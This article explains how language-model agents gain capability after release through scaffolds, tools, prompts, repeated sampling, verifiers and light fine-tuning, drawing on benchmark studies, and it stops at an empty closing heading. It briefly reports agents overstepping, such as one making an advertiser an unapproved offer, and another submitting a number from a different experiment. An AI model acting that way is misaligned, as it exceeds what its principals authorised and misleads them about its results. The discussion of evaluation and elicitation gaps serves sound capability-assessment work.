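# How AI models get better after release without retraining: scaffolds, tools, prompts and light fine-tuning

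## What can change after a model is released

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its responses depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Few organisations can afford this training. After release the weights normally stay fixed, but people can still make the model more useful. They can write better instructions, connect it to a search engine or a code interpreter, give it more time, run it several times and keep the best result, or train it a little further on a small set of examples. Some of these changes have nearly doubled the share of test tasks that a model completes, while others have made no measurable difference.

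The size of these gains matters to anyone who relies on tests run at release. Developers and government institutes use such tests partly to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a model judged harmless in one set-up may be considerably more capable in another.

### The parts of an agent

Most of the improvement after release concerns agents, which are language models that act through software instead of only answering questions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model paired with a harness. The harness, or scaffold, is ordinary code that determines what text reaches the model, which actions are possible, what the system stores between steps, when the work stops and how the system checks the result. A programmer can rewrite all of it without changing the model's weights.

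The prompt is the text that the scaffold sends to the model. It contains the task, general instructions and descriptions of the tools, which are functions such as running a command or searching the web. A language model can only request a command, by writing the request in an agreed format. The scaffold then runs the command and adds the output to the prompt for the next call.

Engineers measure all this text in tokens, or word fragments. The context window is the most tokens the model can handle in a single call, and it comes with the model. Whoever runs the agent sets the token budget, which limits the total for the whole task. Budgets run out quickly because the scaffold typically resends the entire history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model has read about 5 million tokens in total by step 100.

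*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop of acting and reading the result its standard form. At step t, an agent has a context c_t, the record of all observations and actions so far, and picks an action a_t from a set A, such as the possible searches of Wikipedia. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An element of L, called a "thought", is added to the context, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t), and the next action can build on it. A thought does not affect the outside world or return an observation. The main experiments used Google's PaLM with frozen weights, and one to six worked examples in the prompt were enough to produce the pattern of thought, action and observation.

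ReAct's results varied a great deal by task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, PaLM answered 27.4% correctly with ReAct's combination of thoughts and actions, 25.7% with actions alone, and 29.4% with reasoning alone and no access to Wikipedia. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of game tasks by 34 percentage points.

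The reason ReAct worked is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, not to mixing thoughts with actions. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms was enough to hurt performance. This objection applies more to the original prompts than to the loop of reasoning and acting, which is still in use. *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends a ReAct agent as the baseline for judging more complicated ones. The agent's default prompt contains no worked examples, only an instruction to reason before acting.

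### One task through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. Codex assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which files the agent may change, the current folder and the user's request. The model returns a short piece of reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and calls the model again. The model can use further rounds to read the source code and edit the README. The loop ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of a tool request, in this case a note that it has added the diagram.

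Even in a job this small, every part can go wrong. A bug in the scaffold may cut off the end of the prompt, so that the word "diagram" never reaches the model. A tool may be awkward to use. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that the company's model made mistakes with relative file paths once the agent had left the project's main folder. The mistakes stopped when the engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths. The loop can also end too early, because a model sometimes writes that it will call a tool but doesn't call it, and a scaffold that treats the absence of a call as the end of the job will stop there. In a long job, the history may outgrow the context window. Codex then replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction, which may drop a detail that the edit needed. The budget may also run out before the model has edited anything.

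Other failures come from the model's weights. The model may misunderstand how the parts of the program fit together and draw a neat diagram that doesn't match the program.

The evaluation organisation METR (2024) built its guidelines for testing agents around how easily a failure can be fixed. It classes a failure as "spurious" if a bug fix, a small change to the scaffold or a little training would remove it on practically any task, and as "real" if no obvious fix exists. It places trade-offs between the two, such as careful checking that helps on one task but exhausts the budget on another. METR presented the scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested experimentally. The categories are also hard to tell apart, since a failure to keep track of a long task may be due to the model's weights, or a scaffold that nobody has yet thought of might fix it.

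The grader can also make mistakes. Yao and colleagues read a sample of 50 ReAct answers that had been marked wrong on HotpotQA, and found that 29% were right but did not match the wording of the answer key. They attributed another 47% to faulty reasoning and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.

### What people can change later

Anyone who can send text to a model can change everything described here except the weights. Much of this only requires changing a setting. In the AI Security Institute's ReAct agent, for example, a single function has options for the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts (one by default), the compaction method, and a way to generate several responses and pick the best. Fine-tuning requires either a copy of the weights or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service.

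*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts published techniques for improving a trained model into five categories. The list is meant to be broadly representative but not exhaustive. For each technique, the paper estimates the cost and the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much extra training would have brought the same improvement. The table gives one example from each category. The one-time cost is the computing needed for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training; the running cost is a multiple of the ordinary cost of using the model.

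| Category | Example | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | none | 10× |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through a tree of possible actions and reflects on failures | none | about 80× |
| Choice of solution | A verifier that rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | about 0.05% | 200× |
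| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 10% | 1× |

The categories overlap, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent scaffold often generates several candidates too. The list of categories is also out of date in one respect. In 2023, adding a tool often meant fine-tuning the model to use it. Codex now gives the model written descriptions of its tools, and users can add more.

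Davidson and colleagues did not list a larger token budget as a separate category. They treated extra computing at the time of use mostly as something an enhancement requires. Researchers have since studied it directly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) kept one simple ReAct-style scaffold and varied how many tokens and submissions the models could use, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. They concluded that scores depend on such protocol choices as well as on the model.

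### What counts as a post-release gain

The term "post-training enhancement", which Davidson and colleagues use, covers anything done after the first and most expensive phase of training. It therefore includes teaching a raw model to follow instructions, which developers normally do before release. A post-release gain is narrower. Let p(w, h, b) be the success rate of weights w in scaffold h with token budget b, on a fixed set of tasks and with a fixed, correct grader. The scaffold here includes the prompt, the tools and any method of choosing among answers. If the launch-time score came from the set-up (w₀, h₀, b₀) and a later team uses (w₁, h₁, b₁), the gain is

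G = p(w₁, h₁, b₁) − p(w₀, h₀, b₀),

where w₁ is either identical to w₀ or the product of light fine-tuning, at a cost of about 1% of the original training compute or less.

A scaffold invented after a model's release clearly counts as a post-release change. ReAct, published in October 2022, was one for every model already in use at the time.

Gains from a scaffold that existed at launch but was not used in the launch test are harder to classify. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 78% on a test of reproducing scientific results when Anthropic's own coding scaffold replaced the testers' standard one. The model itself had not improved in the days between the two results, and a user with the right software could have had the higher score from the start. The gain still counts because the definition uses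 the set-up behind the launch-time score as its baseline, and a reader of that score would have expected 42%.

A developer's own update to the weights counts here if it is known to have used little training, just as anyone else's fine-tuning would. Developers seldom publish how much training an update used, however, and when the amount is unknown, the update is best treated as a new model with its own launch-time score. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 is one such update. The limit on training also excludes some of the techniques of Davidson and colleagues, including the scientific fine-tuning in the table. The limit applies only to the amount of training, and even light training may do more than bring out what a model could already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can teach a model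 behaviour that it would not have produced on its own.

Correcting a grading error does not count as an improvement, because the agent's work stays the same. Kapoor's figure for Opus 4.5 rose again, from 78% to 95%, after the testers accepted valid answers that the automatic grader had rejected and dropped one impossible task. The 95% is not comparable with the original 42% until the earlier run gets the same correction. Fixing a bug in the scaffold, such as a prompt that was losing its last lines, does count because the agent then completes more tasks.

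### The elicitation gap and the choice of baseline

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and what the same model would score with better elicitation. It is a shortfall in one measurement, whereas a post-release gain is a change between two dates. The same points can be both. The 36 points that Opus 4.5 gained from a change of scaffold were an elicitation gap at the first test and became a post-release gain when somebody ran the second. A gap can also remain permanently if nobody tries the better set-up. For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, holds that a claim about a model is really a claim about a test configuration if it omits the elicitation used.

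The size of a measured improvement depends on where the measurement starts. An experiment by METR (2024) separated the effect of OpenAI's training of GPT-4 from that of METR's own work on the scaffold. On 195 tasks in a basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time and the June 2023 version 30%. METR then added better tools, a new prompt format and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step, which raised the rate to 38%. The improvement is 33 percentage points measured from the raw model but 8 measured from the June version, and the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. METR also ran the June version in two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its basic agent. A team that started from either could have reported a larger gain with the same final rate of 38%.

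The upper end of the elicitation gap is also uncertain, because nobody knows what the best possible scaffold would achieve. METR's engineers closed 8 points of the gap with limited access to the model, and they expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. To measure how far a launch-time score can mislead, the baseline should be the set-up that produced the score, however poor. To measure how fast scaffolds are improving, it should be the best set-up available on launch day. By that second measure, Opus 4.5's 36-point gain would be zero if the better scaffold was already as good when the model came out.

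## How a rare success can become a reliable one

An agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, although the weights, the scaffold and the task are the same. One reason is that the software running a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs drift apart. For one task in one set-up, let p be the success rate per attempt, meaning the chance that a single independent try succeeds. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all of them do:

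pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

These two numbers can be very far apart. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which agents attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The model Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task in all 20 runs averaged only 17.60%.

People can turn a rare success into a reliable one by running the agent many times and keeping a good result, by reducing the errors at each step, or by changing how the model usually approaches the task.

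### Many tries and a perfect check

If a model solves a task on 5% of independent tries, 59 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. If it solves the task on 1% of tries, it needs 299. Retrying is useful only if you can tell which try succeeded. That requires a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly), a proof checker or another language model.

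The best-known demonstration of the method is in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in an open-source scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. With one attempt per bug, the model solved 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per bug and the same weights and scaffold, at least one attempt succeeded on 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

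A bug counted as solved in the 56% figure if any of its 250 patches passed the benchmark's own tests. Somebody who already has such tests could get this result, but most people who report a bug don't have them. The tests also gave inconsistent results for the same patch on 11.3% of the bugs, though Brown and colleagues' findings were similar when they left those bugs out.

The formula for pass@k applies to one task at a time, and applying it to a benchmark average gives answers that are much too high. An average of 15.9% would predict a success on practically every bug within 250 tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a similar example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 mathematics problems. The model's average success rate of 27% would give 96% at 10 tries if all the problems were equally hard for it. The rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never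 solves 44 of the 128. Extra tries help most on tasks where p is low but not negligible, and an average doesn't show how many of those there are.

### What an imperfect check does

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If a model tries a task 10,000 times with a 5% chance of success (p = 5%), about 500 answers will be right and 9,500 wrong. A verifier that accepts all the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones (f = 5%) will let through 475 wrong answers, so only 51% of the accepted answers will be right. If f is 1%, it will let through 95 wrong answers, and 84% of the accepted answers will be right.

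More tries make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but they do not change the share of accepted answers that are right. Iyengar derives an exact formula for the chance of submitting a right answer after N tries, if the system picks at random among the accepted ones. It is the fraction above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one try. For p = 5% it gives these values:

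| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 10 tries | 59 tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 82% | 84% |
| 5% | 33% | 51% | 51% |

With only a few tries, the quality of the verifier hardly matters. With many, it matters more than anything else.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed this ceiling on short programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They accepted any program that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran it through a much larger hidden set. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries. When the researchers also penalized wrong programs, since a hidden bug can do damage, the best number of tries was often below 10, even with computing treated as free. Problems that need many tries tend to be hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more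 likely to be wrong.

Language models used as judges can have error rates well above 5%. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight such judges accepted on average 93% of the right answers to a set of mathematics problems and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, an accepted answer to a problem with p = 5% would be right about 9% of the time. Asking more judges did not help, because a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted to 53%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine verdicts improved the final success rate by 1 to 5 percentage points.

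A verifier can also reject good work. In another of Iyengar's data sets, a coding agent solved 32.5% of bugs with one attempt at each. When a language model screened the patches, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

### Majority voting

When answers are short enough to compare, a system can submit the most common one instead of using a verifier. This works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if it is rare. If a model gives the right number 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes over dozens of other numbers, the right number will almost always win a large enough vote. But if 40% of its answers are the same wrong number, that number will win. Sampling more answers makes this outcome more certain, even as pass@k keeps rising towards 100%.

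Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. As the number of samples per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried choosing one answer per problem by majority voting or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, even with the method that improved most, the share of problems where the chosen answer was right rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

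The gap is smaller in newer models, but it remains. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems from 20 model configurations. The most accurate configuration got 75.56% of its answers right, and at least one of its 80 answers was right for 91.67% of the problems. Voting raised accuracy to 78.33%, a gain of about 3 points out of a possible 16. Choosing the answer with the highest average probability per token reached only 65.83%, worse than picking one at random.

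### Checking and repairing

A scaffold can also use a verifier's feedback to improve an answer, as well as to accept or reject it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a scaffold for the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. The model writes a proof and then gets a second allowance of tokens to improve it. The same model, with a different prompt, checks the proof line by line and lists false steps and gaps in the argument. The model then uses the list to correct the proof, and the cycle repeats. The scaffold accepts a proof only after it passes five checks.

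If each check let through 30% of wrong proofs independently of the others, 0.24% of wrong proofs would pass all five. A correct proof with a 95% chance of passing each check would pass all five 77% of the time, and a new run could make up for a correct proof that was rejected. The checks are probably not independent, since Iyengar's judges often accepted the same wrong answers. Huang and Yang report that their verifier seldom missed serious errors, but they did not measure how often it did.

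With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems (83%, although the paper gives the figure as 85.7%). When MathArena, a group that tests models on mathematics competitions, had each model write 32 solutions and choose its own best, the accuracies were between 21% and 38%, so the scaffold achieved far more than repetition and selection alone.

The Olympiad result doesn't show how reliable the scaffold was, because Huang and Yang ran it until they got a solution and give no success rate per run. MathArena provided better evidence by testing the published code on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code came out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself and 94.5% in the scaffold.

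### Fewer errors at each step

Long tasks can fail often even when every step is easy. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds in about 5% of runs (0.97^100). At 99% per step it succeeds in about 37% of runs, and at 99.9% in about 90%. Cutting the error rate per step from 3% to 0.1% therefore turns a rare success into a fairly reliable one, even though accuracy on single steps rises by only about three percentage points.

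An agent can also become more reliable by noticing its errors and undoing them. If it makes errors at 3% of the steps in a 100-step task but catches and repairs 90% of them, the harmful error rate is 0.3% and the whole task succeeds 74% of the time. If it repairs 97%, the task succeeds 91% of the time. Scaffolds help when they run the tests after every edit or return a clear error message, as long as the agent can still reverse the mistake. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that all steps are equally hard. Real tasks often have one or two steps where most runs fail, and then improving the other steps helps little.

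The most extreme demonstration is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models asked to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

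Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The scaffold kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single vote is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

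p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The chance of completing s steps without an error is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power s. The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, so a million correct moves in a row would be practically impossible without voting. If the winning answer must lead by two votes, the formula gives about a 35% chance of a million correct moves, and with a lead of three, about 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

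The researchers used a lead of three, and the system completed all the moves without an error. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were wrong unusually often. Discarding them mattered because errors were not quite independent. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

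The puzzle suits the method better than most work does. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Every step was tiny and had one right answer, which made votes easy to compare. Comparing votes is harder in programming, where two good programmers may fix the same bug with different code. Voting also requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one at any step. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated carrying out a plan from finding one, which they leave to future work. Their result shows that a scaffold can remove almost all random errors from a long task if someone has already divided it into steps that the model usually gets right.

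### Making the good attempt the usual one

Sometimes a model fails because it rarely chooses the approach that works. Suppose an agent fixes a certain bug 95% of the time if it first reproduces the fault, and never if it starts editing straight away. If it reproduces the fault in one run out of 20, its success rate is about 5%. An instruction that makes it do so in 19 runs out of 20 raises the rate to about 90%, although the model is no better at any part of the work.

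Prompts and light fine-tuning can both change habits in this way. The user then needs only one attempt and no verifier, which is a large advantage over repetition. But somebody has to find out beforehand which habit is good. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts means checking solutions at training time instead of during use, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that an imperfect verifier will put wrong solutions among the training examples. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, propose using results from repeated runs to guide such training towards consistency. A large gap between pass@k and p means there are good attempts to learn from, but it does not predict how much the training will help.

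Making an agent's runs more alike does not always make it more reliable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) turned off the random choice of tokens in three small models that operate a desktop computer. Two became more reliable. The third, a Qwen model, got worse, and the tasks it stopped completing reliably outnumbered those it started completing reliably by 20. Without randomness, a model follows its most likely course every time, which may be a bad one.

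### When none of this works

Repetition doesn't help on a task where p is zero. Brown and colleagues found that none of the eight small Pythia models solved any problem from a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 tries per problem. Iyengar counted 26 bugs that none of 175 submitted systems had solved, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, another version of the same benchmark. All three models in Huang and Yang's scaffold failed on the sixth Olympiad problem. For such tasks, a better scaffold has to supply something missing, such as a tool or information, or training has to teach the model something new.

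A row of failures does not prove that p is zero, however. In one set of Hariri and colleagues' results, a model failed all 80 tries on 650 of 3,600 questions. For any one of these questions, 80 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The grading may also be wrong. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a larger Llama model never got one school mathematics problem right in 10,000 tries, and the answer key turned out to be wrong.

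Many tasks have no usable check because judging the result is as hard as producing it, or the result only becomes clear much later. In other tasks, the attempts themselves have consequences. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on office work among simulated colleagues. The best agent completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% in all three. In half of the 32 tasks with mixed results, a failing run did something the agent was supposed to avoid, such as making an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. In a real office, a later successful run would not undo that offer. Repetition is safe only when the attempts run in a copy of the real environment and only the chosen result is applied to the real one.

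The other obstacle is errors that all tries share. A misleading bug report affects every run in the same way, and a model that checks its own work may overlook the mistake it made. Switching between models helps less when they fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies, mostly failed on the same mathematics problems. Dividing the tries between them added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures had been independent.

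### What a study has to show

A higher benchmark average does not show that rare successes became reliable. An agent that succeeds half the time on each of ten tasks has the same average as one that always solves five and never solves the other five. But the first agent has only about a 0.1% chance of solving any given task in all of ten runs, while the second is certain to do so on five of the tasks. Models can therefore rank differently by reliability than by average success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average success rate but second by the estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 runs.

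To show that a rare success has become reliable, researchers have to run the same tasks several times in both the old set-up and the new one, use the same grader, and report the results for each task. They also need to choose the tasks fairly. If they pick tasks that failed in a single earlier run, some will succeed the next time by luck, even without any improvement. One remedy is to select tasks using one batch of runs and measure the old success rate using another.

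Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues come close to this design. They ran each task three times per set-up, called it reliably solved if all three runs succeeded, and counted how many tasks became reliable and how many stopped being so. When they rewrote the instructions to spell out what the grader expected, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved reliably rose from 45% to 58%, a net gain of 48 tasks. Letting the agent retry up to five times after a failure produced a similar net gain of 41 tasks, though in this set-up the benchmark told the agent when it had failed. Having the model repeatedly refine its plans helped GPT-5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a net loss of 15 tasks after one round.

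Even this does not prove that rare successes became reliable. A task that went from two successes in three runs to three in three counts as a gain, though success on it was never rare. Three runs are also too few to establish reliability, since an agent with a 60% success rate will pass all three 22% of the time. Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a true rate of 74%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95% takes 59 successes in a row. A task with a 5% success rate needs the same number of tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

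Few studies show whether individual tasks go from rare to reliable success. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the average success rate on a first attempt, too often from a single run. Comparing this rate before and after a scaffold change can show that the agent now solves more of the benchmark, but not that it now reliably solves any particular task it used to solve only rarely.

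## Scaffolds and tools that raised scores

Changing a single search query can turn a task that a model always fails into one that it almost always completes. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-8B 128 times on each of 300 HotpotQA questions, first in a standard scaffold and then in an improved one. One question depended on an article about the film producer George Litto. The standard scaffold used its second search to repeat the question in different words. It never found the article in 128 runs, and the model answered that the producer of *Blow Out* was not mentioned. The improved scaffold used its second search to look up the name found in the first. It found the article in 125 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122.

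### What a better scaffold changes

The HotpotQA scaffold found information that the model had been missing. Other improvements help the model to use information that it already has.

Running code is a common example. A model that can run a program gets an error message when it fails, instead of having to predict what the program will do from reading it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.4 had to rerun the analysis from a published paper. In OpenAI's Codex, the program crashed because a file path was too long for the operating system. The model used the error message to find the cause, changed one setting and got the right result. In an older scaffold called CORE-Agent, the same model found the data folder empty because its links pointed to a directory that did not exist. It searched the web for the paper's results instead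 of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment.

This difference in recovery was common across the 390 runs that Nadgir and colleagues examined. Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of a fault and repaired it, but 67.8% of the time when they abandoned the paper's code and wrote their own version. They made direct repairs in 82% of runs in Codex and 49% in CORE-Agent. Part of the gap in success may arise because agents are more likely to start afresh when a repair is hard, but the gap was about the same, 96% against 68%, on the 26 tasks where both strategies occurred.

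Better handling of memory and context can mean showing the model less. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested scaffolds that choose which solved examples to show a model before it classifies a new case. The best earlier scaffold, built by hand, added about 50,800 tokens of context and averaged 40.9% accuracy over three datasets. A new scaffold added 11,400 tokens and averaged 48.6%.

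A scaffold can also impose a plan. Agentless has the model find a bug, write a repair and validate it, in that fixed order. According to results that Guo and colleagues collected, GPT-4o solved 194 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified with Agentless and 116 with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose each step. Stronger models seem to need less of this help. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 384 of the bugs with mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code and leaves nearly all the planning to the model, and 388 with OpenHands, a much larger system.

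### Project Naptime

Google's security research team, Project Zero, gave an early demonstration of how much tools can matter. Glazunov and Brand (2024) retested several models on CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark that asks models to find flaws in small artificial programs. In Meta's version, the model had to answer immediately after reading the program, without writing out any reasoning or running anything. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on one group of tests, where 1.0 means a full solution and lower scores give partial credit.

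Glazunov and Brand's scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. The model could take up to 16 steps per try, and the scaffold checked each solution automatically. The table shows average scores for the same group of tests, counting the best of 1 or 20 tries. The "no tools" scores come from Glazunov and Brand's rerun of Meta's prompt.

| Model | No tools, 1 try | No tools, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
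|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

More tries would not have made up for the lack of tools. Without tools, models earned only partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at around 0.50 however many tries the models got.

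The two weaker models gained little, apparently because they could not reliably combine so many tools in one run. The prompt was also part of the problem, because it didn't specify what kind of solution the tests required. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 tries rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

On a second, harder group of tests, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared. The best score in Meta's paper was 0.24, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with Naptime and 20 tries. However, Glazunov and Brand had also made the tests detect crashes more consistently, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single try from 0.16 to 0.32. They then found that many of the programs had an unintended easy solution. With that solution removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without it, at 20 tries each. On a single try, it scored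 0.32 with Naptime and 0.26 without it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is useful for comparing scaffolds because many teams have run the same models on its 500 bugs. In Guo and colleagues' collection of results, the largest difference between scaffolds is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 33.6% of the bugs with SWE-agent and 53.6% with PatchPilot, another public scaffold. But the lower score is for the June 2024 version of the model, while the other scores are for the October 2024 version wherever the source specifies a version. Without the June result, the scores range only from 49.0% to 53.6%. Much of the 20-point difference may therefore come from Anthropic's update to the model rather than from the scaffold.

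The table gives the lowest and highest results in public scaffolds for each of four other models. The last column shows the difference as a share of the bugs the model failed to fix in the weaker scaffold.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points | 21% |
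| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 points | 3% |

The differences between scaffolds shrink from one model to the next. For the first three models, this is only because stronger models leave fewer bugs unsolved; the better scaffold removed about a fifth of the failures each time. Opus 4.5 doesn't fit this pattern, but its row compares only two scaffolds, and they differ by four bugs, well within the noise of a single run. These results are not a controlled experiment, because they come from leaderboards and company reports with different settings, such as how long the model may reason. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% with Anthropic's own scaffold, which is not public.

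The gap is wider when a deliberately simple scaffold is compared with the best public one. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use the model reached 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues note that the top scaffolds usually provide more tools or more computing, and often contain prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate instructions for isolating a bug and for writing tests. The 29-point gap therefore reflects everything that went into the best result, including extra computing.

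They used the two kinds of result to make separate forecasts for January 2026, 54% for models in a simple scaffold and 87% for the best systems. The actual gap was much smaller. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, which was far above the 54% forecast. It scored 80.9% in Anthropic's scaffold, below the 87% forecast for the best systems. The forecasts did not account for models that reason at length before acting, as Opus 4.5 did in mini-SWE-agent.

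The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a similar narrowing. The institute compared the strongest model of each period in a simple ReAct agent with the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outsiders. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate" on SWE-bench. This could mean 40 percentage points or 40% of the lower rate. For most of the period, a new model in the simple agent did not match the best agent of the previous generation.

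The institute saw signs of convergence in its latest results. It suggested that scaffolds may be losing their value as models improve, that the benchmark may be running out of unsolved tasks, or that developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for the newest models.

Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line, count against the first explanation. Its leaderboard requires five tries at each task. Among the 20 models that Guo and colleagues found with results in at least three scaffolds, the median difference between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model than Opus 4.5, ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. Some of the spread comes from the different prompts and budgets that teams used in their entries, but scaffolds clearly still mattered for strong models.

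### CORE-Bench and its grader

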